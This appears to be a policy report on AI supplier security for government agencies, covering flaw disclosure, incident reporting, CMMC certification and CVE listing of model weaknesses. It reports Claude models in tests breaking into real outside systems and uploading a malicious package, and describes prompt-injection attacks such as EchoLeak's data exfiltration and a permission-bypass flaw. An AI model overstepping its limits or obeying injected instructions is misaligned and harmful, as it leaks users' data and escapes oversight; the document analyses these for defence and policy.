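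### How outsiders' findings reach an agency

Researchers outside the company find many flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the developer privately and give it time to respond, often 90 days, before publishing. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for such reports.

Both practices come from ordinary software, and they fit AI models imperfectly. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, so disclosure worked much as it would for a coding error. But OpenAI's bug bounty, launched that spring, excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what the model writes. An attack may also work on several companies' models, as CAISI found with hijacking, but the researcher may report it to only one.

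Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would file a standard flaw report that identifies the system and version, describes what happened and how to reproduce it, and names the policy or expectation violated. Developers would run disclosure programs that accept reports of more than coding errors, and would promise not to sue people who follow the rules. A coordination center would then send each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw.

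That last step requires competitors to share sensitive information. A July 2026 bill, which Banks cosponsored, would allow developers to share it through bodies such as CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026).

None of this automatically informs the agency. The maker of the document assistant might hear from its model developer that a new kind of hidden instruction works, and wait for a fix without telling any customers. A contract can require the supplier to pass on flaw reports that affect the agency's version. The agency needs to know what an attacker could achieve and what to switch off until the flaw is fixed. The reports can leave out the attack itself, which would be dangerous to circulate widely.

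### The Claude test incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

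A certificate of no known defects would not have revealed any of this. An assessor of the company's controls might have noticed the misconfigured network, but would not have learned how the models would behave on it.

The reporting rules would have treated these incidents differently. GSA's clause probably wouldn't have required a notice, because it covers only incidents that may affect government data. The House program covers AI systems within the Defense Department, so it might not cover a test at a developer. Gillibrand's June bill fits best, since its seven-day list includes "unauthorized autonomous action." S. 5601 seems to cover such behavior too, but Anthropic may not be a covered contractor. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May 2026 agreements, and it is unclear whether the company's earlier contract would still count toward the $100 million.

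Anthropic published its findings without any of these laws requiring it to, which somewhat weakens the case for a legal duty. A duty would have added a deadline and a named recipient, and would have applied the same rules to less forthcoming companies. A duty could not have produced the full explanation in seven days, because working out why a model behaved as it did takes longer. The June bill allows for this with a first report followed by updates.

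The incidents change little for an agency that only uses its assistant to summarize letters. An agency that gives an AI agent access to its network learns from them that it should block outside connections itself instead of relying on telling the model where it may go. Buyers should be careful about using such disclosures to rank suppliers, because the company that investigates most thoroughly will have the most to report.

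### What counts as material

Suppose researchers find 20 minor jailbreaks a week for each product and an agency uses 40 products. If suppliers had to report them all, the agency would get 800 notices a week, and its staff could easily miss a serious one.

The word "material" is supposed to prevent this, but companies could exploit it. As Vincent describes S. 5601, the seven days begin when the contractor discovers that an issue is material, so a company could gain time by being slow to decide whether it is. The June bill is stricter because its deadline runs from when the contractor discovers behavior that the Pentagon's guidance lists or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". The Pentagon would have to publish examples within 90 days of the law's passage.

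An agency can be more precise in its own contract. It might require the supplier of the document assistant to report within seven days any attack that makes the assistant send a file outside the agency, or that raises the success rate on the agreed test from below 0.1% to above 1%. A jailbreak that makes the assistant write a rude poem could wait for a quarterly summary. The supplier would have to rerun the test whenever a promising new attack appeared, but both sides would know in advance what the supplier had to report, and a court could tell whether it had done so.

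### Who reads the reports

Under the June bill, a first report would go to the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. The secretary would then send it to the contracting officer, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, Cyber Command and at least three other offices, and notify Congress within seven days. Wide circulation makes it harder to suppress a report, but each office may assume that another is dealing with it.

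The House plan for a single responsible official looks better in this respect, but the May draft provides no dedicated staff or money for the job. NIST's backlog of ordinary software flaws shows what can happen when reports grow faster than the team that handles them. Small civilian agencies have an even harder time, because a contracting officer may receive a notice that somebody has altered the documents a model searches and have nobody to ask whether it matters.

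Investigators could help with the largest incidents. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that House Republicans proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board in November 2026 to determine the causes of major attacks and suggest ways to prevent more. The board would have no enforcement power, and its findings would not expose anyone to liability. That should make companies more willing to talk to it than to a customer who can sue them for triple damages.

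### When no safer model exists

A notice is most useful if the agency can act on it. GSA's clause lets the government suspend a model, and OMB wants contracts to allow a return to an older version. But if the supplier reports a new kind of hidden instruction that works on every leading model, switching suppliers does little to protect the agency, and the older version may be easier to attack.

The agency can still tighten its own limits on the assistant, for example by disconnecting it from email the same day. The AI INSIGHT Act, another of the November bills, would help civilian agencies do this for AI agents. Its sponsor says agencies could see which agents are running on their networks, restrict each one to the access it needs, and shut it off if necessary.

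The office can realistically shut off the document assistant only if the work can continue without it. The June bill would require the Pentagon, before deploying AI for its most consequential uses, to have fallback procedures for when a system fails or is compromised. The same precaution makes sense for the document assistant, because if the office has let go of the staff who used to summarize case files, it will probably keep the assistant running whatever is in the notice.

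## The view that certification costs more than it gives

Suppliers have to pay to prove that they meet an agency's requirements, usually before they have earned anything from the contract. Some critics think certification costs more than the extra security is worth. In 2026 these critics included the officials in charge of the Pentagon's certification program, CMMC. On July 13, they suspended a requirement for outside assessments that would have started to apply to many defense contracts four months later.

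### A quote for a five-person company

Lyndon Lattie, chief executive of the five-person company SmartCert, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 for a CMMC Level 2 assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That price covered preparation, the outside assessor and any repairs needed to pass. It is almost $40,000 per person, while a large contractor can spread the cost of similar work over thousands of employees and many contracts. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* points out that a company seeking its first defense contract may also have to spend the money before it can compete, which favors companies that already have compliant networks.

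Suppose a company of this size makes the document assistant, and an Army office offers it $150,000 a year. If the work involves sensitive files, the company might reasonably decide to sell to law firms instead. The office would then buy from a bigger supplier, whose assistant might be easier to fool with a hidden instruction. The rule could leave the office with a less secure product by narrowing its choice of suppliers.

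Certification can also delay a purchase. Small and mid-sized suppliers complained of long waits for outside assessments, and some told Reuters that the waits and costs were making them reconsider defense work, according to CNA (2026). For AI, the delay would mostly affect newcomers, because a company whose network has already passed can offer a new model without another assessment.

Critics also complain that certification rewards paperwork. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in September that "compliance doesn't equal security." *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that she objected to checking a company at a single point in time when threats change constantly. She also complained that CMMC was all about data and had nothing on keeping a factory's production line running through an attack. Lockheed Martin's rules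 for its own suppliers show how a certificate can replace a closer look. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a news page run by a company that sells compliance software, reports that suppliers who report a Level 2 assessment skip Lockheed's risk survey and get a "Green" rating by default, even if they assessed themselves.

Davies's colleague Michael Duffey, who heads acquisition at the Pentagon, spoke of CMMC's "paralyzing costs". Kelly Loeffler, who heads the Small Business Administration (SBA), called compliance an "untenable barrier". Outside the government, opinion is more divided. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, the National Defense Industrial Association and the Professional Services Council all told the Pentagon that unclear labeling of sensitive information drives up costs. But the Professional Services Council wanted the department "to improve execution, not to postpone or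 weaken the requirements", according to Secureframe. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's experts, according to Cummings's *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (2026). Even Lattie told the subcommittee that the answer was "not to lower the bar". So critics more often complain that too many companies need a certificate, and that getting one costs too much, than argue that nobody should check companies' security.

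### What the Pentagon suspended

The Pentagon had planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. The first began on November 10, 2025, and relied on self-assessments. From November 10, 2026, many contractors with sensitive information would have needed an outside assessment to win new contracts. Level 3 would have followed in 2027, and the program would have covered all applicable contracts by late 2028.

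On July 13, Davies signed a memo putting all pending and future CMMC milestones on hold "until further notice", and Duffey signed one telling contracting officers how to apply the hold, according to National Law Review (2026). Contracting officers had to amend open solicitations to remove any requirement for an outside Level 2 assessment or for Level 3. They would remove it from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next administrative change, so some companies had to keep meeting it for a while. The department also stopped granting CMMC waivers during the review. A further memo on September 3 told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments but keep those for self-assessments.

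Contractors' underlying duties did not change. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) lists what remains in force: the 110 controls, the self-assessment scores that companies submit to the government, the yearly affirmations, and the duty to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The government can still inspect selected companies itself.

This only partly fits Davies's argument. A Level 2 self-assessment lasts three years, as an outside assessment does, so it is also a check at a single point in time. Her criticism is a good reason for continuous monitoring, but the suspension mainly removed the outside assessor who would have checked the company's answers.

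### The task force

Davies set up a task force to review the whole program in 60 days. The task force drew on several Pentagon offices, the SBA and the White House, but she would not name its members, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). She promised to publish the task force's report.

The task force also put seven questions to industry, five of them about cost and administrative burden. By August 14 it had received more than 1,100 responses, with over 10,000 pages of documents. Davies reported that more than half favored the suspension and some level of reform. This is weak evidence of what contractors generally think, because the notice was titled "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden" and probably attracted the companies with the most to complain about. Harper reports that Davies acknowledged a different worry among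 the firms that carry out assessments, about how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules.

By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). On November 18, with the suspension still in place, Lattie told the House subcommittee that the task force had concluded that clearer labeling of sensitive information could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

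Without clear labels, a company can't tell which drawings are sensitive, so it has to protect all of them and every computer that handles them. Large contractors also demand Level 2 from subcontractors that may never receive sensitive files. CSIS compares this to buying insurance, since a large contractor takes a risk if it later shares such a file with an uncertified company. But the subcontractor pays for that insurance, even if it never receives a sensitive file to protect.

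### What the cost figures include

The published estimates of what CMMC costs differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars, largely because they measure different things.

| Source of the figure | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, reported by GAO | $4,042 to $117,768 | One assessment, depending on the type |
| Pentagon, reported by CSIS | About $102,000 | A small company's first outside Level 2 assessment, with preparation and staff time; about $31,000 of this goes to the assessor |
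| SBA | Up to about $388,600 | Total compliance costs for a small company that may assess itself |
| SBA | Up to about $593,800 | Total compliance costs for a small company that needs an outside assessment |
| SmartCert | Just under $200,000 | A quote for preparation, assessment and repairs at one five-person company |

The first row comes from *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The Pentagon's figure of $102,000 is for a company that already has the 110 controls in place. It excludes new equipment, security staff and the work of bringing a weak network up to standard, which can cost more than the assessment. The SBA's figures are for total compliance costs, but SBA (2026) does not itemize them. They are also upper figures, so a typical company may pay much less.

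Defenders of CMMC reply that certification didn't cause most of these costs. Defense contractors with sensitive information have had to follow the NIST standard since 2017, and Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026) argues that CMMC only added a check on whether they do. This is a strong reply when a company faces a $400,000 bill because it never installed controls it had already promised. But it doesn't apply to a subcontractor that handles no sensitive files and needs Level 2 only because a larger company demands it.

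Based on the SBA's own estimates, the suspension also appears to save less than its supporters hope. The two estimates differ by about $205,000, so a company that assesses itself would still pay roughly two-thirds of the full cost. It could save more by skipping some controls and hoping that nobody checks, but CMMC was meant to stop that.

Some subcontractors may not save even the price of the assessment, because the large contractors that hire them may still require one. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that sells assessments, only 23.3% of these large contractors were relaxing their requirements for outside assessments, and 39.5% were still deciding, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026).

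Public money could help small companies with the cost. The Senate's stalled defense bill includes grants of up to $100,000 each for small businesses and newcomers, with a total budget of $50 million. That would fund 500 companies at the maximum grant.

### How many companies and how many assessors

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, according to GAO, and roughly three-quarters of them are small. Many of these don't handle sensitive information and would never need an outside assessment. The SBA counts more than 120,000 small businesses affected by the second phase. RADICL, a company that sells security services, estimates in *What the CMMC Phase II Pause Means for Your Compliance Program* that 118,000 to 180,000 contractors of any size would eventually need an assessment.

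The SBA contrasted its 120,000 businesses with "only about 100 approved assessors". That number matches the number of firms authorized to carry out assessments (103 in March), and each firm can use many assessors. GAO counted 633 certified individuals in December 2025, and RADICL reports 1,082 by mid-2026.

Even with 1,082 assessors, there was a serious shortage. Each assessment needs three assessors, so they could form about 360 teams. If 118,000 companies each needed an assessment every three years, each team would have to complete about 109 a year, or roughly two a week. By the middle of 2026, only 1,866 companies had passed.

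The SBA also exaggerated the rush. It warned that starting the second phase on time would have required all of those businesses to seek compliance. But the Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, had explained in June that November 10 was only the date when the requirement could begin to appear in new solicitations. Companies didn't all need a certificate by then, so demand would have grown over several years, and the number of assessors was rising quickly. It is unclear whether that number would have risen fast enough, and GAO criticized the Pentagon for having no documented plan in case it didn't. Officials told GAO that they could issue waivers, but GAO thought that heavy use of them could undermine the program's purpose.

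### What inspectors find when they check

Without outside assessments, the Pentagon relies mainly on the scores that companies give themselves. The 2019 audit of nine contractors and the LOGZONE case cast doubt on those scores, and so does a 2022 review by the Pentagon's inspector general. According to CSIS, the review covered 10 research contractors and found that all of them violated the NIST standard.

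A settlement much larger than LOGZONE's followed in November 2026, when ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million. The companies had worked on contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 they lacked required controls, submitted inaccurate assessments and went for long periods without a written security plan. It also alleged that they stored sensitive engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure it met federal requirements. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the allegations did not identify a specific breach.

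These cases show that a self-assessment can be badly wrong. They can't show how often this happens, because the two reviews together covered only 19 companies and the government settles cases with companies it already suspects. A better measure would compare each company's own score with the one an outside assessor gave it soon afterward, and include the companies that failed.

Supporters of self-attestation can answer that the False Claims Act punishes companies that lie. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that the suspension could increase companies' exposure under the Act by making self-assessment the main form of proof. But lawsuits are slow. The ILC companies' alleged violations began almost nine years before the settlement, and a payment to the government doesn't retrieve stolen drawings. Small suppliers can hold valuable drawings. In August 2026 IEH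 Corporation, which makes connectors used in the Patriot missile system, disclosed that an attacker had broken into an employee's mailbox and could have read engineering documents there. The company found no evidence that anyone had taken data.

Outside assessors have a weakness too, because the company they assess pays them and may prefer a lenient firm. The Pentagon partly guards against this by requiring assessment firms to pass a government assessment of their own networks and by having the Cyber AB supervise them. The Cyber AB's chief executive, Matt Travis, says an outside Level 2 certificate gives customers the highest level of assurance. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the cases above support the narrower claim that someone other than the supplier should check the supplier's security.

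### Whether certified suppliers suffer fewer breaches

A certificate could be accurate and still do little to stop hackers. To test whether certification helps, researchers would have to compare breaches at certified suppliers with breaches at similar uncertified ones. None of the main evidence in the dispute over the suspension makes that comparison. The SBA's figures are about costs, and GAO's 2026 report examined how well the Pentagon had planned the program. Redspin, which sells certification services, ran an opinion survey in which 75% of respondents saw value in certification beyond eligibility for contracts, and 58.3% of those mentioned better security.

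The Pentagon itself seems unsure whether self-assessments improve security in practice, since that was one of the seven questions it asked in July (Holland & Knight, 2026). It has some of the data needed to find out, because contractors with sensitive information must report cyber incidents whether or not they hold a certificate. It could compare the reports of certified and uncertified companies of similar size.

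The results could be biased in either direction. Companies that sought a certificate early probably cared more about security to begin with, which would make certification look more effective than it is. But the controls require companies to keep logs and watch for intruders, so certified companies may discover and report more of the breaches they suffer. There is also little history to study, since the Pentagon finalized the current program rules only in October 2024.

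Both sides are therefore arguing from incomplete evidence. The critics have shown that certification is expensive for some small companies and that assessors were scarce, but not how many suppliers left because of certification. Neither the SBA's announcement nor the Reuters report gives a count. The defenders have shown that some companies make false or careless statements about their controls, but not how much hacking an outside assessment prevents.

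### What the suspension means for AI suppliers

The suspension doesn't change section 1513, which ties the Pentagon's AI security framework to CMMC. The 110 controls, the scoring method and the government's own assessors are also still available. But the suspension puts on hold the parts of CMMC that the framework would probably need most. Level 3 is the closest CMMC comes to what Congress wants for the most capable AI systems, and the private assessors could have checked many AI suppliers that the government's own assessors won't have time to visit.

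The Pentagon could let AI companies assess themselves for now. The civilian rule proposed in June for contractors with sensitive information would also rely on self-attestation with no outside assessment, according to Secureframe. Self-assessment would be a poor choice for model weights, because testing can't reveal a theft and the buyer would have only the developer's word about its controls.

The argument about cost is also much weaker for the companies that hold the most valuable weights. The SBA's highest estimate, $593,800, is less than a tenth of a percent of the $1 billion in research spending that would bring an AI developer under the Banks–Gillibrand bill. Protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service would cost far more than CMMC Level 2, and the SBA's figures can't be used to estimate that cost. Still, a developer of this size can't plausibly argue that paying for an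 outside assessment would drive it out of the market.

The small company that builds the document assistant on someone else's model has a much better case for relief. It holds no valuable weights, and its main security duty is to protect the Army's case files. Two witnesses at the November hearing proposed shared online environments where small suppliers could work with sensitive information without building secure systems of their own. The Pentagon has been trying this on a small scale, and one pilot had 75 participants in July 2025, according to GAO. An assessor could check such an environment once for all the companies that use it. If the five-person company set up its product there, it would have far less of its own network to secure.

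## Whether a model's weaknesses can be put in a finite list

A certificate of no known defects depends on a list of defects that people can count, tell apart, match to versions of a product, and close, so that they no longer count against the supplier. The flaw in the document assistant's PDF component meets all four conditions. It is a single coding mistake with its own CVE identifier, it affects every version before the patch, and installing the patch closes it.

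A model that obeys a hidden line in a case file is much harder to list. Musser and colleagues, who summarized a 2022 workshop of security and AI specialists, describe four differences between vulnerabilities in AI and in ordinary software:

- AI vulnerabilities come from a complicated interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers can rarely predict them before training, and nobody can test every input afterward.
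- A repair may require retraining the model, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at its normal work, and may not be feasible at all.
- A weakness may be short-lived or local. Some organizations retrain their models constantly and others adapt one central model for many devices, so an attack or a defense may work on one version and fail on the next.
- People often can't agree on what counts as a vulnerability. Someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may be attacking it or may just be outdoors.

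The workshop's participants still thought the CVE system was probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities and saw no need for a separate one. So accepting all four differences doesn't settle whether a list can work.

### How many inputs there are

Nobody could list the harmful inputs one by one. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, is

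50,000^20 ≈ 10^94

The CVE list held about 327,000 records in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Even if only one string in a trillion trillion fooled the assistant, about 10^70 strings would fool it.

This alone proves very little, because ordinary software has even more possible inputs. There are about 10^240,000 different files of 100 kilobytes, and the PDF component has to handle any of them. Suppose its flaw is that it never checks the length a file states for an image. If the stated length is false, the component writes past the end of the memory reserved for the image, and an attacker can use that to run code. The patch compares the stated length with the available space. This one check stops every file with a false length, including files nobody has written yet, and a programmer can confirm this by reading a few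 lines of code.

The number of separate repairs a product needs therefore matters most. A short list can cover an enormous number of inputs if each repair covers a whole set of them.

Nobody knows how to write that kind of repair for a model. Engineers have no rule that identifies exactly the texts that make the assistant leave a complaint out of a summary. They can train the model on examples of hidden instructions, but the training changes a huge number of parameters at once, and nobody can tell by reading the parameters which texts will still work. If researchers eventually learn to find and remove whatever makes a model follow instructions in a document, the weakness could have an entry like any other.

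### When two attacks are one weakness

Suppose one tester hides an instruction in white text, another writes it in French, and another disguises it as a footnote from the agency's director. They may have found three weaknesses or only one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) tell the organizations that issue identifiers for flaws to consider whether someone could fix each flaw independently of the others. With ordinary software, engineers can check whether one change to the code stops all three attacks. With a model, they would have to retrain it and test again, and they might find that the white text no longer works, the French works half as often, and the footnote works as well as before.

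An issuer who can't tell whether two flaws can be fixed independently should assign them a single identifier. The document assistant would probably get one entry, for sometimes following instructions in documents. That would be equally true of competing products, so the entry wouldn't help an agency find the product that is hardest to fool.

Weaknesses are also harder to list because models often choose their words partly at random. The same file can fool the assistant on one attempt and fail on the next. One file that reliably crashes a program may be enough to report an ordinary bug, but Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that evidence of a flaw in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. If an attack works in 3 of 100 attempts, someone must decide whether 3% is enough to list the flaw, and whether a supplier that reduces the rate to 2% has done enough to close the entry.

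It isn't always clear whether a model that follows instructions in a document has done anything wrong. A clerk may want it to, for example when the document contains the agency's own template for replies.

### What happened when CERT tried it on paper

The most careful study of this question comes from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates reports of software flaws and can issue CVE identifiers itself. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, worked through what would follow if flaws in machine learning received identifiers. (Spring later helped organize the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe, so the two works aren't fully independent.)

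Spring and colleagues considered giving a CVE identifier to gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Developers use some form of it for nearly all modern models. CERT had already published a note warning that attackers can force wrong answers from any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) trained this way. The CVE rules called for a single identifier when a method cannot be used securely, and the current rules still do, so one entry would have covered almost the entire market. It would have received the maximum severity score, 10.0, which Spring and colleagues thought probably revealed a problem with the scoring system. No one would have been responsible for the repair, because no one owns gradient descent.

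Spring and colleagues also considered giving an identifier to each trained model. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two well-known models for detecting people in images. An entry for a particular model can include practical advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that shows up as heat is much harder to make. They expected at most several hundred such entries a year, which the CVE program could easily have handled. But every published model would have had an open entry, because at the time no defense held up against an attacker who knew how it worked.

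For a purchasing rule, I think the most important point in the paper is about the word "known".

Federal agencies usually read an instruction to patch all known vulnerabilities as covering those in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. If every model had an unpatched entry, no supplier could truthfully certify a model as free of known defects, and if no model had an entry, every supplier could. In either case, the certificate would not help an agency compare offers.

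Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation. CERT's note about gradient descent qualified for an identifier under a literal reading of the rules, but several of CERT's own analysts preferred to treat it as a category of weakness, partly because the only known remedy was to put layers of protection around the model. Identifiers might have made owners realize how much risk they had taken, but they might also have discouraged researchers from publishing their models.

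### Finding the affected version

Matching a weakness to a version looks easier, because anyone with a model's weights can compute a digital fingerprint from them, a short code that changes if any parameter does. A buyer and a researcher can compare fingerprints to confirm that they have the same model. But the assistant's behavior also depends on its standing instructions, filters and tools, which the fingerprint doesn't cover. And if the model runs on someone else's servers, the agency can't compute the fingerprint because it doesn't have the weights.

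Copies of a model also make its weaknesses harder to list. The developers of one model that the T-shirt fooled released it in two programming languages, and other people then built their own versions. Spring and colleagues noted that no public list showed which products used which models, and that suppliers might call their choice of algorithm a trade secret and refuse to disclose it. GSA's rule on advance notice of planned changes would help an agency keep track of its own assistant, but not of those used by others.

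The CVE system has similar trouble with ordinary software. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. This condition therefore seems more like a record-keeping problem, which suppliers could largely solve if buyers insisted.

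Closing an entry is harder, though the CVE rules don't require a fix before an issuer assigns an identifier. The list already includes flaws in products that nobody maintains. An agency can usually replace an abandoned product with a maintained one, but if it replaces one language model with another, someone can still fool the new model.

### What the impossibility results prove

Better training and filtering might reduce a model's weaknesses to a short list. Three theoretical arguments suggest limits to this, but each relies on assumptions that real products only partly meet.

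Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that adversarial examples will exist as long as a model makes any errors on an ordinary test, according to *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018). An attacker who can choose the input only has to find one of those errors. If the license-plate camera misreads one plate in 1,000, someone can look for the angle or smear of mud that causes the mistake and reproduce it.

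In another 2018 paper, *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and a different group of colleagues proved how close such errors must be in a simple case. They studied points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere with many dimensions. Suppose the sphere has radius 1 and d dimensions, and a classifier is wrong on a small share μ of its surface. The average distance from a point to the nearest error is then at most about

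−Φ⁻¹(μ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the formula for randomized smoothing. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 0.1%, this comes to 3.09 / 22.4, or about 0.14. Two points chosen at random are typically 1.41 apart, so most correct answers have an error quite close by.

Photographs of license plates aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so nobody can work out the camera's weakness from this formula. An error may also be hard to find, or useless to the attacker. But a supplier whose own test report shows errors has no good basis for claiming that adversarial examples don't exist. Siva Kumar and colleagues ask whether a drone maker was negligent for using image recognition if even the best systems make errors. They found no industry standard that a court could use to decide.

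In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Yotam Wolf and colleagues (2023) assumed that a language model behaves like a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, and that the two write differently enough for a reader to tell them apart. Training can make the badly behaved writer very rare without removing it. An attacker can then write a prompt that sounds like this writer, and each sentence makes the model more likely to continue in the same way.

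A simplified version of the mathematics shows how quickly this works. Let α be the initial share of the badly behaved writer, and suppose each sentence multiplies the odds in its favor by e^β on average. The odds are even after about

n = (1/β) × ln((1 − α) / α)

sentences. If β is 1 and α is one in a million, n is about 14. If further training reduces α to one in a billion, n rises only to about 21. A thousandfold improvement in ordinary behavior therefore costs the attacker seven more sentences. Wolf and colleagues also showed that, under their assumptions, fixed protective instructions at the start of a conversation only make the attacker's prompt longer.

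The result doesn't apply if training removes the behavior completely, and nobody has measured α and β for a product like the document assistant. The proof also shows only that a prompt triggering the behavior exists, not how hard it is to find, and an agency can limit how much text an outsider may submit. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a low rate of bad behavior in normal use as proof that a weakness has been fixed.

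*LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (Glukhov et al., 2023) examines filters that check a model's output. One of its arguments uses a result from computer science that no program can correctly determine what every other program will do. A model can write programs, so no filter can always judge its output correctly by meaning. This argument assumes outputs of unlimited length, which no real product has.

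Their argument about codes is more practical. Suppose the document assistant follows a hidden instruction to replace every letter of a case file according to a secret table and send the result to an outside address. A filter that searches for names and case numbers won't find any. The attack works only if the model can apply the code and the recipient can reverse it. Today's models can easily apply simple codes. Glukhov and colleagues also pointed out that a user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. In a similar case, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build a browser attack step by step.

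Filters are still useful, since many attackers will not bother with a code. A code also doesn't help an attacker get past restrictions that ignore meaning, such as a block on all outgoing messages.

All three arguments are about whether a successful attack exists, so they don't directly refute a certificate that covers only listed flaws. They do count against a supplier's claim to have found and closed every way of fooling its model.

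### CVE identifiers for prompt injection

Despite these difficulties, companies have issued CVE identifiers for prompt injection. The best-known example is CVE-2025-32711, which Microsoft published in June 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email. Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, named it EchoLeak.

In Aim's attack, an attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions and put confidential text into the web address of an image. Her browser tried to load the image, which sent the text to the attacker. Aim had worded the email so that Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed it, and used an approved Microsoft address to pass the text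 along.

The entry covers information disclosure through this one product. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had no update to install or version number to check and had to take Microsoft's word that the flaw was fixed. The repair closed the route that Aim had found, but it didn't cover every email that might mislead the model, and any other way to get data out would be a new flaw.

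Other entries fit the list better. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a record of a task or problem). The entry gives exact ranges of affected versions, so an agency can check whether its copy is affected.

An August 2026 entry shows even more clearly how one fix can block countless prompts. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools lets AI agents run programs, and normally asks a person for permission first. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a crafted prompt could bypass this step by using one tool to send another a setting that turned off the permission request. An attacker could have worded the prompt in endless ways, but every version depended on the software accepting that setting. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5.

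These entries support the workshop's view that the CVE system can handle many AI vulnerabilities. If the document assistant can email a case file to a stranger, engineers can find the code that allows it and change it. They can't fix the missing complaint the same way, because that attack uses only the assistant's ability to read the file and write a summary, which it needs to do its job.

At least one entry concerns a model directly. Spring and colleagues note that Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID login system, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". So a supplier can list a model's weakness, tie it to a software version and declare it fixed. But Apple didn't release details of its response, and outsiders can't tell from the entry whether the new models resist every similar trick or mainly the one reported.

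### What the CVE program's rules allow

The CVE Program has been working on its position for more than two years. In August 2024 it was planning a series of blog posts on which AI problems fell within its scope (CVE Program, 2024). Its AI working group later gave the CVE Board a draft playbook for organizations that release products with AI (CVE Board, 2025). The group told the board that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

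The current rules took effect on August 25, 2026, and mention AI in only one provision. It bars issuers from deciding whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology. The provision also covers cloud services, which partly answers Seifried's 2022 complaint that the program's coverage of them was limited. The rules have no specific test for prompt injection or jailbreaks, so issuers have to apply general rules.

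One of these rules, especially relevant to jailbreaks, is that issuers should not normally count it as a vulnerability when someone gets around a detection method that is "inherently imperfect". For example, a virus scanner doesn't get a CVE identifier each time it misses a new virus. There are exceptions if the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Keller reports in *No CVE, no problem?* that the working group's early view was that this rule covers much prompt injection, but that attacks involving a classic security weakness can receive identifiers. It is still a matter of judgment whether a model's trained refusals count as an imperfect detection method, and an issuer who can't decide should err on the side of assigning an identifier.

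NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a stricter position. The company, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argues that a model fooled by a prompt is working as designed, and that the fault lies with the application that exposed it. It compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters commands into a website's form and the website passes them to its database. The website's developers are at fault in that case, because the database is working as designed.

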